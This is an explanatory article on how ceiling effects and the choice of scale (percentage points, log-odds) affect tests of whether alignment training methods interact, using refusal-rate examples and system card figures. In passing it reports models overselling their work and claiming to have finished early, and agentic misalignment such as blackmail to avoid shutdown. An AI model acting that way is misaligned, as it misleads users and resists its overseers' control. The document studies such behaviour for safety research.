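# Ceiling effects and the choice of scale when testing whether alignment training factors interact

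## What does it mean for two alignment training factors to interact?

Alignment training aims to make an AI language model behave as its developers intend, for example by helping with ordinary requests and declining dangerous ones. Developers normally apply more than one training method to the same model. Two training choices interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Epidemiologists study interactions between exposures such as smoking and asbestos, and their definitions apply to model training almost unchanged.

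### How developers build an assistant

Developers first train a neural network to predict how a document continues, using a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many different characters. Given a transcript in which a user has asked something and an "Assistant" is about to answer, a base model will already produce a plausible reply. Post-training, which covers all later training, adjusts the model so that its replies come closer to what the developers want.

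Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to predict good responses to a set of prompts. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that documents its own training recipe, SFT teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

Preference training needs comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers fit a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses similar data but trains the language model directly on pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO therefore needs neither the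 reward model nor the reinforcement-learning loop.

Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program replaces the learned reward model. The program might compare a maths answer with the known solution or run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) summarises these methods by saying that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

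Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a complete example in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), continued with 100 billion tokens of selected material in a "midtraining" stage, and then trained the models to handle longer documents. After that, they applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

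The team reports gains at each post-training stage of its reasoning model, but each gain is relative to the model from the stage before. The gain from DPO is what DPO adds to a model that has already had SFT, so it doesn't show what DPO would have done without SFT. Adding stages one at a time leaves most of the possible combinations untested.

### Why the combination matters

Researchers who think that current assistants behave well disagree about the reason. Marks and colleagues trace good behaviour to characters the model learned to simulate in pretraining, one of which post-training draws out and refines. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, credits post-training, where simple interventions have proved very effective. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) credits both stages, arguing that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining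 and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adds two conditions that may not last. Humans can still check what the models do, and developers have mostly used so little reinforcement learning that it pulls out a character the base model already contained.

None of these accounts makes a numerical prediction, but they suggest different ones. If pretraining supplies a conception of good conduct and post-training only directs the model toward it, neither should achieve much alone. If enough of either can produce the behaviour, a developer who already has one gains little from adding the other. If each contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, their effects add up. The difference matters to a developer who wants to drop an expensive ingredient, because doing so loses nothing if either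 is enough but loses the whole benefit if both are necessary.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. A model can do all of this and still refuse most harmful prompts. A finding about how two training factors interact therefore applies to the behaviour that was measured, and may not hold for another.

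### The 2×2 experiment

A factor is a training choice that an experiment varies. The simplest design has two factors with two settings each, which gives four combinations, or cells. The experimenters train at least one model per cell and measure the same outcome in all four. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with and without extra documents about AI systems behaving well, and tested them before and after the same SFT and DPO. Each pretraining run took roughly 20,000 processor-hours on high-end chips, which partly explains why experiments that fill all four cells are rare.

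For Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, interaction means that the separate effects of the factors do not combine additively. To put a number on this, write p₀₀ for the outcome with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the outcomes with only the first or only the second, and p₁₁ for the outcome with both. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, take the joint effect and subtract the two separate effects:

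(p₁₁ − p₀₀) − [(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)]

This simplifies to

interaction contrast = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

which VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call the standard interaction contrast. Rearranged as (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀), it is the effect of the first factor when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. A contrast of zero means that the factors add up.

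Suppose that a model refuses 50% of harmful prompts with neither factor, 60% with safety text in pretraining, 70% with preference training and 80% with both. The safety text adds 10 points with or without preference training, and the contrast is 80 − 60 − 70 + 50 = 0. The contrast is positive in a lung cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol use as their example. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline risk would predict 1.51% for people with both exposures. The contrast is the remaining 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of that group's risk.

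Two idealised patterns depart from additivity in opposite directions. Under conjunctive dependence, the outcome is good, or at least improves, only when both factors are present. Under redundancy, either factor alone is enough.

| Pattern | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0 points |
| Conjunctive dependence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% | +45 points |
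| Redundancy | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | −45 points |

The last two rows begin and end at the same rates, so an experimenter who compares only the untreated model with the fully treated one sees a 45-point rise in both cases and cannot tell the two apart.

Partial designs can mislead about how much each ingredient matters. In ablation, a common one, the experimenter starts from the full recipe, removes one ingredient at a time and records how much of the improvement is lost. Under redundancy, each removal loses nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither ingredient matters. Under conjunctive dependence, each removal loses 45 points, and the two losses sum to 90, twice the actual improvement. If the experimenter instead adds one ingredient at a time to the untreated model, each looks useless under conjunctive dependence and fully responsible for the improvement under redundancy. With all four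 cells, the experimenter can tell which situation applies, at least when the rates are as clean as these.

The sign of the contrast depends on which outcome the experimenters count. If every reply is either harmful or a refusal, counting harmful replies instead of refusals reverses the sign of the contrast without changing its size.

### Refusal rates and harmlessness rates

The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. Methods differ in what they count as declining. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a short list of stock phrases like "I can't help with that". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a second language model judge each reply under written rules. Under those rules, a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the dangerous details counts as compliance, while a reply that stays on topic but leaves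 out the usable specifics counts as a refusal. Matching on stock phrases could easily misclassify both replies.

The judge in that paper can also label a reply ambiguous. Ambiguous replies count toward the total but not as compliance, so a harmful compliance rate of 5% does not necessarily mean a refusal rate of 95%.

The harmlessness rate is the share of replies that a human or automated judge finds free of harmful content. It overlaps with the refusal rate because refusals are nearly always harmless, but a model can also answer a risky prompt harmlessly. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares eight model releases, places refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale. Anthropic's Claude models scored low on that scale partly because they refused more often than the others. If one training factor makes a model refuse more and another makes its answers more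 careful, the harmlessness rate combines both changes into one number.

### Odds, log-odds and the ends of the scale

Both measures are percentages, so they can't go below 0 or above 100. A factor that adds 10 percentage points to a rate of 50% cannot add 10 points to a rate of 95%. For this reason, statisticians often convert a rate p to odds, p/(1 − p), which is the number of successes per failure. A refusal rate of 90% gives odds of 9, meaning nine refusals for every reply that complies. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds.

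| Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

Rates below 50% mirror those above with the sign reversed, so 10% has log-odds of −2.20 and 1% has −4.60. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds.

The steps between the rows are close to equal in log-odds, at 2.20, 2.40 and 2.31, but in percentage points they are 40, 9 and 0.9. Each step cuts the number of failures to a fifth or a tenth of what it was. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so they also magnify measurement errors there. If a judge mislabels one refusal in every hundred replies, a true rate of 50% is measured as 49%, which lowers the log-odds by only 0.04. The same mistake turns 99% into 98% and lowers the log-odds by 0.70.

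A ceiling effect occurs when differences are hidden because scores are close to the measure's maximum. A floor effect is the same problem near the minimum. For example, suppose one model refuses 99.9% of harmful prompts in the long run and another refuses 99.99%. On a test of 200 independent prompts, the first has about an 82% chance of a perfect score and the second about 98%, so the experimenter will usually record 100% for both. In log-odds, the models differ by 2.30, which is slightly more than the difference between 50% and 90%.

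Results this close to the limits are common in alignment work. Garriga-Alonso quotes an experiment in which firm instructions for or against a misbehaviour drove its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%. Leike reports that Anthropic countered agentic misalignment (harmful acts by a model working as an agent, such as blackmail to avoid shutdown) with supervised training data, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, and the rate then fell to "essentially 0". This is encouraging for the combination, but it doesn't show whether one of the three methods would have been enough. If someone had tested each method alone and also found rates near zero, the floor at 0% would have hidden any remaining difference between them.

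Saying that a rate conceals a difference assumes that something underlies the rate. This is usually called a latent propensity, an unobserved tendency to behave in a certain way. The measured rate rises with this propensity, but two models can differ in propensity and still have measured rates that look identical. Tice and colleagues use "propensity" more loosely, for tendencies that they measure directly as the share of test questions on which a model picks the misaligned option. The distinction between latent propensity and measured rate matters for interactions because the effects of two factors might add up in one but not the other.

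Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale, as the additive table from earlier shows. Its rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% have a contrast of exactly zero in percentage points. Converted to log-odds, they become 0, 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and the contrast is 0.13. VanderWeele and Knol point out more generally that if both factors affect the outcome and don't interact in differences between rates, they must interact in ratios of rates, and vice versa. If we know only that two factors interact on some scale, we therefore know little more than that both affect the outcome.

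Some interactions disappear under a suitable change of scale, and Berrington de González and Cox call these removable. They also warn that a departure from additivity does not necessarily imply anything about the underlying mechanism. A researcher who wants to know whether safety text and preference training work only together has four percentages, one for each combination of the two. The researcher must choose a scale on which to compare them, and the highest is often just below the ceiling. What can these percentages show about whether the two factors act jointly?

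## When can a change of scale make an interaction disappear?

Four refusal rates, one for each combination of two training factors being present or absent, are often not enough to show whether the factors interact. The same two factors can look redundant, additive or dependent on each other, depending only on how often the model refused before either was applied.

### The same two factors at different baselines

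Suppose that preference training and adding safety text to pretraining each multiply the odds of refusal by 9, whether or not the other is present. A model that refuses 50% of harmful prompts without either factor has odds of 1. Either factor alone raises the odds to 9, which is a refusal rate of 90%. Both together raise them to 81, a rate of 98.8%. The interaction contrast is 98.8 − 90 − 90 + 50, or about −31 points. Whichever factor comes first adds 40 points and the other then adds less than 9, so the two look largely redundant.

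If a model refuses only 1% of harmful prompts, its odds of refusal are 1/99. Either factor raises the odds to 1/11 (8.3%), and both together raise them to 9/11 (45%). The contrast is +29 points. Each factor alone adds about 7 points while the two together add 44, which looks like conjunctive dependence. From a baseline of 10%, the effects of the same factors add exactly in percentage points.

| Neither | Either alone | Both | Contrast in percentage points | Contrast in log-odds |
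|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% | +29.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | −31.2 | 0 |

The log-odds contrast is zero in every row because each factor always adds ln 9, or about 2.20. The percentage-point contrast varies because the curve that converts log-odds into rates is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and flatter toward 0% and 100%. From a baseline of 1%, the second step of 2.20 falls on a steeper part of the curve than the first, so it adds more points. From 50%, the second step adds fewer points because the curve flattens near the top. Two laboratories that measure the interaction in percentage points could therefore apply these factors to base models that differ only in their starting refusal rate and publish opposite conclusions.

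### Each scale has its own "no interaction"

Log-odds give a consistent answer here only because the example assumes that the factors multiply the odds. Other pairs of factors are additive on other scales. Suppose the model refuses 50% of harmful prompts with neither factor, 90% with either one alone and 98% with both. Its failure rates are then 50%, 10%, 10% and 2%. Each factor alone cuts failures to a fifth, and the two together cut them to a twenty-fifth, so the contrast in the logarithms of the failure rates is zero. In log-odds of refusal, the cells are 0, 2.20, 2.20 and 3.89, and the contrast is −0.50.

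The table below compares these rates with the earlier ones that began at 50%. It shows the negative of the log failure rate, so that a higher number means more refusal on all three scales.

| Refusal rates | Percentage points | Log-odds | Log failure rate, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 90, 90, 98.8% | −31.2 | 0 | +0.49 |
| 50, 90, 90, 98% | −32.0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The rows differ in only one cell, by less than one percentage point. Even so, the interaction in the first row is negative, zero or positive depending on the column.

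"No interaction" is therefore a different hypothesis on each scale. In percentage points, it means a factor adds the same number of refusals per hundred prompts with or without the other factor. In log-odds, it means a factor multiplies the odds of refusal by the same amount either way. On the log failure scale, it means a factor prevents the same share of the failures that would otherwise occur. Two of these hypotheses can hold at once by coincidence, as they do for the 10% baseline above, but usually at most one does.

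An interaction can have opposite signs on two scales, and more data would not resolve the conflict. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company of 10,000 employees that tests whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring lowered the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop in percentage points was larger for on-site workers, at 13.9 against 3.4. But mentoring cut the risk of quitting by 76% for remote workers and only 30% for on-site workers, and the effect in log-odds was also larger for remote workers, at 1.46 against 0.59. The interaction had opposite signs in percentage points and log-odds, and its 95% interval excluded zero on both scales. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision the company has to make.

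### From the measured rate to what lies behind it

A researcher might transform a refusal rate to study what the rate reflects rather than the rate itself. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that in memory research a response probability is interesting only because it reflects something in a theory, such as the quality of the information a person has stored. Researchers rarely know the exact relation between the two and usually assume only that the probability rises when the theoretical quantity rises. In symbols, p = f(x), where p is the measured rate, x is the quantity of interest and f is an unknown, strictly increasing function. For refusal, x would be the latent propensity to refuse.

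Loftus imagined an experiment in which people try to recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition and falls less over time. A researcher might conclude that the stored information is better in the first condition, gets worse with time, and gets worse faster in the second condition. The first two claims hold for any increasing f, since a higher recall rate always means a higher x. The third compares the sizes of two drops that start at different levels, and equal drops in the recall rate can correspond to unequal drops in x.

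To demonstrate this, Loftus drew four possible curves through the same data. With a straight line, forgetting was faster in the second condition, as the raw rates suggested. The other three curves all flattened toward the top, but one kept the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. So knowing that the curve flattens toward the top was not enough to determine even the direction of the interaction.

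The problem also arises with measures other than probabilities. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) borrow an example from Loftus about a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. No ceiling or floor is involved, so keeping refusal rates away from 0% and 100% would not by itself make an interaction independent of scale.

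Sometimes a researcher knows more about the curve than that it rises. Loftus showed that if it flattens steadily as the rate rises, an interaction in which the gap between conditions widens at higher rates must also exist in x. The gap widens this way in the table that began at 1%. Its contrast in x is +0.43 under the curve p = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which flattens throughout, but zero under the S-shaped curve that corresponds to log-odds. An S-shaped curve steepens before it flattens, so Loftus concluded that knowing only that the curve is S-shaped helps no more than knowing that it rises.

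A researcher can avoid the problem by making claims only about the measured rate. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to such claims, for example that after a week older adults have lost more of the studied material than younger adults. Likewise, a developer who wants to know how many harmful prompts a finished model will answer can work in percentage points. But the claim that safety text makes preference training "less effective" is ambiguous. It could mean that preference training adds fewer percentage points to the refusal rate, which can be checked directly against the data, or that it changes the model's propensities less, which can be checked only with an assumption about f.

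The same ambiguity can arise even when the researcher measures the outcome perfectly. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) describes an imaginary experiment on runners preparing for a 5-kilometre race. Some receive their free registration three months ahead instead of one week ahead, and some train with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, so the four groups train 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week. Their race times are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. The two factors add up in training runs, but in minutes they have an interaction contrast of +4, because each further run helps less than the one before. This interaction appears even though the stopwatch is accurate and neither factor changes how many runs the other adds. In a language model, two factors could also add up at an intermediate step, such as how reliably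 the model recognises a dangerous request, and still interact in the refusal rate.

### The rule for a 2×2 table

Some interactions remain under every strictly increasing transformation g of the rates. Such a transformation preserves the order of the rates but can change everything else about them.

Rohrer and Arslan explain why the transformation must be *strictly* increasing. A constant function is monotonic in the loose sense that it never decreases, but it removes every interaction by giving all cells the same value. A ceiling likewise gives all values beyond the end of the scale the same score, so it can hide even an interaction that no strictly increasing transformation removes.

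If each factor has a nonzero effect at both levels of the other, the interaction is removable if and only if each factor's effect has the same direction at both levels.

The proof has two halves. Start with a transformation g that makes the contrast zero. Then

g(p₁₁) − g(p₀₁) = g(p₁₀) − g(p₀₀)

The left side is the first factor's effect when the second is present, and the right side is its effect when the second is absent. Since g preserves order, each side has the same sign as the corresponding difference between the original rates. If the first factor raised the refusal rate in one case and lowered it in the other, one side would be positive and the other negative, so they could not be equal. Rearranging the equation to g(p₁₁) − g(p₁₀) = g(p₀₁) − g(p₀₀) gives the same result for the second factor. So if either factor's effect changes direction depending on whether the other is present,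 no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction.

For the other half, suppose that neither factor reverses. If a factor lowers the refusal rate, swap its labels "present" and "absent". This changes the sign of the contrast, but a contrast of zero stays zero. Both factors now raise the rate, so p₀₀ is the lowest of the four, p₁₁ is the highest, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ lie between them. Choose g as follows:

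- g(p₀₀) = 0
- g(p₁₀) = a and g(p₀₁) = b, where a and b are positive numbers in the same order as the two rates, or equal if the rates are equal
- g(p₁₁) = a + b

The values 0, a, b and a + b have the same order as the rates, because a + b is larger than either a or b. Joining the four points with straight lines, and continuing upward beyond them, gives a strictly increasing function. On that scale, the interaction contrast is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0.

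In this construction, g(p₁₁) can be any number above both a and b. The contrast is positive if g(p₁₁) is larger than a + b, zero if it equals a + b, and negative if it is smaller. So when both factors help throughout, the order of the cells alone is compatible with an interaction in either direction or with none. Loftus notes that when both factors have an effect, the absence of an interaction depends on the scale as much as its presence does.

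An increasing transformation can remove even a large interaction if each factor raises the rate whether or not the other is present. Refusal rates of 50% with neither factor, 51% with the first, 52% with the second and 95% with both look strikingly conjunctive, with a contrast of +42 points, but replacing them with 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the interaction. Rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 69%, in the same order, have a contrast of only −11 points, but no increasing transformation can remove the interaction, because the first factor raises refusal from 50% to 60% on its own and lowers it from 70% to 69% when the second is present.

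A graph can hide the reversal in this last table. With the first factor on the horizontal axis, one line rises from 50 to 60 and the other falls from 70 to 69, so the lines don't cross. With the second factor on the axis, one line rises from 50 to 70 and the other from 60 to 69, so they do. Loftus therefore advised readers to consider both versions of the plot.

The rule applies to the long-run rates, but an experimenter has only estimates of them. Loftus warned that sample averages may reverse when the true averages do not, and vice versa. With 200 independent prompts per cell, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 69% is about 4.6 points, so a one-point reversal is very weak evidence of a nonremovable interaction.

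Four unequal rates can fall in 24 different orders. In an addendum to the article by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, the mathematical psychologist Geoffrey Iverson divides these into eight in which neither factor's effect reverses, eight in which one does, and eight in which both do. A change of scale can remove the interaction only in the eight orders without a reversal. However, alignment researchers mostly test factors they expect to help, so tables in which both factors help throughout probably make up much more than a third of those in their work.

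### Exact ties

The idealised tables for redundancy and conjunctive dependence both contain exact ties. Under redundancy the rates were 50%, 95%, 95% and 95%, so the second factor adds 45 points by itself and nothing when the first is present. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps a positive difference positive and a zero difference zero, so it cannot make the two equal. The interaction is therefore nonremovable, by the first half of the proof. The same is true of conjunctive dependence, where the rates were 50%, 50%, 50% and 95%.

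A tie between the two single-factor cells doesn't prevent a change of scale from removing the interaction, because it doesn't mean that either factor has no effect. This is why the interaction could be removed in the tables with two cells at 90%.

Loftus classed interactions that include an effect of exactly zero as interpretable. Wagenmakers and colleagues call them "borderline nonremovable" because the slightest change can reclassify them. If the last cell of the redundancy table were 95.1%, each factor would help in both settings and the interaction would be removable. If it were 94.9%, each factor would do slight harm when the other was present, and the interaction would be nonremovable rather than borderline.

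No finite test can establish which of these is true. If two models each refuse 190 of 200 independent prompts, a conventional 95% interval for the difference between their true rates runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can measure the evidence for an exact zero, though even some Bayesians hesitate to assign a probability to exact equality. Wagenmakers and colleagues are most concerned about conditions that are too easy or too hard, where scores bunch at one end of the scale and a test has little chance of detecting a small difference. A tie at a ceiling is therefore weak evidence for a nonremovable interaction.

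### How often researchers overlook the problem

Wagenmakers and colleagues checked whether psychologists had absorbed Loftus's argument in the 33 years after its publication. Of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks, none mentioned that a transformation can remove some interactions. The team also examined all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. None cited Loftus, and together they reported 66 significant 2×2 interactions. Only four of these were nonremovable without relying on a tie. For almost half of the interactions, the articles didn't report enough tests to classify them, so the team judged them from plots.

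The team then gave a questionnaire to 100 people, including 37 master's students, 36 doctoral students and 19 professors. Each saw graphs from three invented experiments, one with a removable interaction, one with a borderline case and one with a clear reversal. The error bars were narrow enough to rule out chance as an explanation. Each graph had a conclusion below it about a psychological process, for example that a longer delay affects the long-term memory of young adults more than that of older adults. Respondents agreed with the conclusion about as often for the removable interaction as for the borderline one, and somewhat more often for the reversal.

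Only four of the 100 respondents recognised in their written answers that the removable interaction depended on the scale, even though the scoring was generous. According to the team's *Accompanying Materials for “On the Interpretation of Uninterpretable Interactions”*, an answer counted as correct if it mentioned any possible nonlinear relation between the theory and the measurement.

The respondents came from a university psychology department and a seminar on formal models, and the journal covers one specialised field, so these numbers can't be carried over to machine learning. They do show that a published argument and a simple proof are not enough to stop trained researchers from reading interactions directly from a graph.

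### The smallest effect in the table

An interaction isn't the only effect that a change of scale can remove. A 2×2 table contains three effects of this kind, each of which compares the sum of two cells with the sum of the other two:

- first factor: A = (p₁₀ + p₁₁) − (p₀₀ + p₀₁)
- second factor: B = (p₀₁ + p₁₁) − (p₀₀ + p₁₀)
- interaction: I = (p₁₁ + p₀₀) − (p₁₀ + p₀₁)

A and B are the main effects, meaning the effect of each factor across both levels of the other, and I is the interaction contrast. Garcia-Marques and colleagues showed that the smallest of the three, ignoring signs, can always be an artefact of the scale. A change of scale can therefore remove the interaction when it is smaller than both main effects.

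This agrees with the rule about reversals. Adding the expressions for A and I gives 2(p₁₁ − p₀₁), which is twice the first factor's effect when the second is present. Subtracting I from A gives 2(p₁₀ − p₀₀), which is twice its effect when the second is absent. The first factor therefore keeps its direction exactly when its main effect A is larger in absolute size than the interaction I, because only then do A + I and A − I have the same sign. The same calculation works for B.

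A change of scale can always remove one of the effects. If the four rates from lowest to highest are w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, they can be split into two pairs in three ways, each giving one effect. On any increasing scale, w₃ + w₄ is larger than w₁ + w₂, and w₂ + w₄ is larger than w₁ + w₃. But the comparison of w₁ + w₄ with w₂ + w₃, which pairs the highest rate with the lowest, depends on the distances between the rates. It always gives the smallest effect, and a suitable transformation can make that effect positive, negative or zero.

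When both factors help throughout, the highest cell has both factors and the lowest has neither. The interaction contrast gives those two cells the same sign, so a change of scale can remove the interaction. In the table with 50%, 60%, 70% and 69%, the highest cell has only the second factor. The first factor's main effect now gives the highest and lowest cells the same sign, so it is the effect that a change of scale can remove. It is also the smallest in size of the three effects, which are A = 9, B = 29 and I = −11 points. The experimenter can say that the factors interact on every increasing scale, but can't say whether the first factor helps on average without choosing a scale.

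A researcher therefore can't establish both main effects and the interaction without further assumptions. Garcia-Marques and colleagues recommend keeping at least one main effect small when the interaction is the main interest. That advice is awkward for alignment experiments because a safety method with a small main effect is usually not one people would want to use.

### What more than two levels can add

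An experimenter can also detect an interaction that does not depend on scale by using a larger design, such as one that compares several amounts of safety text instead of just some and none.

Giving only one factor more levels is not enough to rule out a change of scale that removes the interaction. Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest a 4×2 design, and argue that a nonlinear scale could not easily explain two straight lines with different slopes across the four levels. Their argument assumes a particular S-shaped curve between the latent quantity and the measurement, and fails when the curve is unknown. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, proved that if the rates in a two-row table increase along every row and column and none are equal, some additive table has the same ordering.

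For example, increasing amounts of safety text might give refusal rates of 10%, 20% and 30% without preference training, and 15%, 45% and 90% with it. The benefit of preference training then grows from 5 points to 25 and then to 60. Replacing the first three rates with 0, 2 and 2.5, and the other three with 1, 3 and 3.5, keeps all six in the same order, but preference training now adds exactly 1 at every amount of safety text. Loftus had already made the same point about forgetting, arguing that measuring recall at 10 and 15 seconds as well as 5 and 20 would not make a conclusion about the speed of forgetting any safer.

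With three levels of each factor, an experimenter can rule out additivity without finding a reversal. The following refusal rates increase along every row and down every column.

| Safety text in pretraining | No preference training | Some | Much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Some | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Much | 55% | 65% | 80% |

Suppose that some increasing transformation makes this table additive. Each transformed rate would then be the sum of a row value and a column value. Call the row values r₁, r₂ and r₃, and the column values c₁, c₂ and c₃. Two of the observed comparisons give

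30% > 25%, so r₁ + c₂ > r₂ + c₁

70% > 65%, so r₂ + c₃ > r₃ + c₂

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling r₂ and c₂ leaves r₁ + c₃ > r₃ + c₁. If an increasing transformation made the rates additive, the rate with much preference training and no safety text would therefore be higher than the rate with much safety text and no preference training. In the table the first is 50% and the second is 55%, so no increasing transformation can make these rates additive.

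This requirement is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out. It comes from conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory about when the order of a set of outcomes is compatible with adding up separate contributions. A change of scale can remove the interaction in any one 2×2 table inside the 3×3 table, because no effect reverses direction, but no single scale removes all of these interactions.

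Loftus gives two tables that differ in one cell. In both, the first two rows are 50%, 70%, 90% and 45%, 50%, 65%. With a third row of 10%, 35%, 40%, the table passes double cancellation and a transformation can make it additive. Changing the 40% to 55% makes the table fail double cancellation, although the order within every row and column stays the same.

If all nine rates are different and increase along every row and column, they can fall in 42 orders, and only six of those violate double cancellation. A larger design allows more checks, one for each choice of three rows and three columns, so a 4×4 design has 16. A single failure rules out additivity on every increasing scale.

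A genuine failure of the check would be strong evidence of an interaction, but it could also mean that the refusal rate doesn't reflect a single latent propensity, as the argument assumes. If refusal depends separately on recognising a harmful request and on being inclined to decline it, the factors might have additive effects on each and still produce a table that fails the check.

Sampling error also makes it hard to tell whether an interaction is removable. All three comparisons in the 3×3 example rest on gaps of 5 points. With 200 independent prompts per cell, the standard error of each difference is between 4 and 5 points, so chance alone could easily reverse one of them, and differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty. Checking the order of the estimated rates by eye is therefore not enough. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) develops a statistical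 test for removable interactions.

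## What does a ceiling hide, and what does it invent?

Checking whether an interaction is removable requires ranking the cells by score, and an experimenter can't rank cells that all score about 100%. Current models often score that high on standard safety tests.

### How close current models are to 100%

A system card describes the tests an AI developer ran on a new model. Anthropic published one in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one model and differ only in the safeguards around it. The table shows how often that model and four earlier ones responded acceptably to risky requests. A single-turn test has one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn test continues through a conversation.

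| Test | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single-turn | 99.90% | 99.95–100% |
| Elections, single-turn | 99.67% | 100% |
| Self-harm, single-turn | 99.30% | 98.80–99.67% |
| Disordered eating, single-turn | 95.69% | 96.89–97.88% |
| Elections, multi-turn | 90% | 88–93% |
| Child safety, multi-turn | 84% | 86–89% |
| Self-harm, multi-turn | 60% | 54–69% |
| Malicious coding-agent requests | 90.3% | 83.6–90.7% |
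| Malicious computer-use tasks | 85.7% | 84.7–93.8% |

The election test has 300 harmful prompts, so a score of 99.67% means one failure. All four earlier models had none. After a perfect score, a new model can only tie or do worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes the model's election results as slightly below those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error.

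Conversations, agent tasks and prompts designed to get past a model's training leave more room below the ceiling. OpenAI reports that on its tests of such "jailbreaks" for cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI also compares the two models on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke failures.

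A model can reach a test's ceiling without getting full marks. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated influence campaigns, and it scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Anthropic judged that the model was at or near the limit of what the simulation could measure, and partly for that reason classed the result as inconclusive.

### Equal changes turn into tiny ones

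Suppose training factors act on the log-odds scale. A small change of x in log-odds then changes a rate p by about p(1 − p)x. The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

The next table shows a training change that doubles the odds of refusal, a gain of 0.69 in log-odds. The last column shows how many independent prompts each model must answer for a conventional test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

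| Before | After | Gain in points | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 130 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 490 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 4,700 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 | 47,000 |

The gap between OpenAI's two models, 59% and 91.5%, is 2.01 in log-odds. The same gain from 99% would give 99.87%, so small differences near the top can matter. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's overall harmless rate was 97.84%, 1.4 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, so it failed almost three times as often.

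Compression affects interactions because it shrinks a factor's effect more in the cells that start higher. Anthropic's disordered-eating results form a 2×2 table, where one factor is the model and the other is whether it had claude.ai's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. A system prompt is not a training choice, but the arithmetic is the same. With the system prompt, Fable 5 went from 97.88% to 99.64% and Fable 5.1 from 95.69% to 99.43%.

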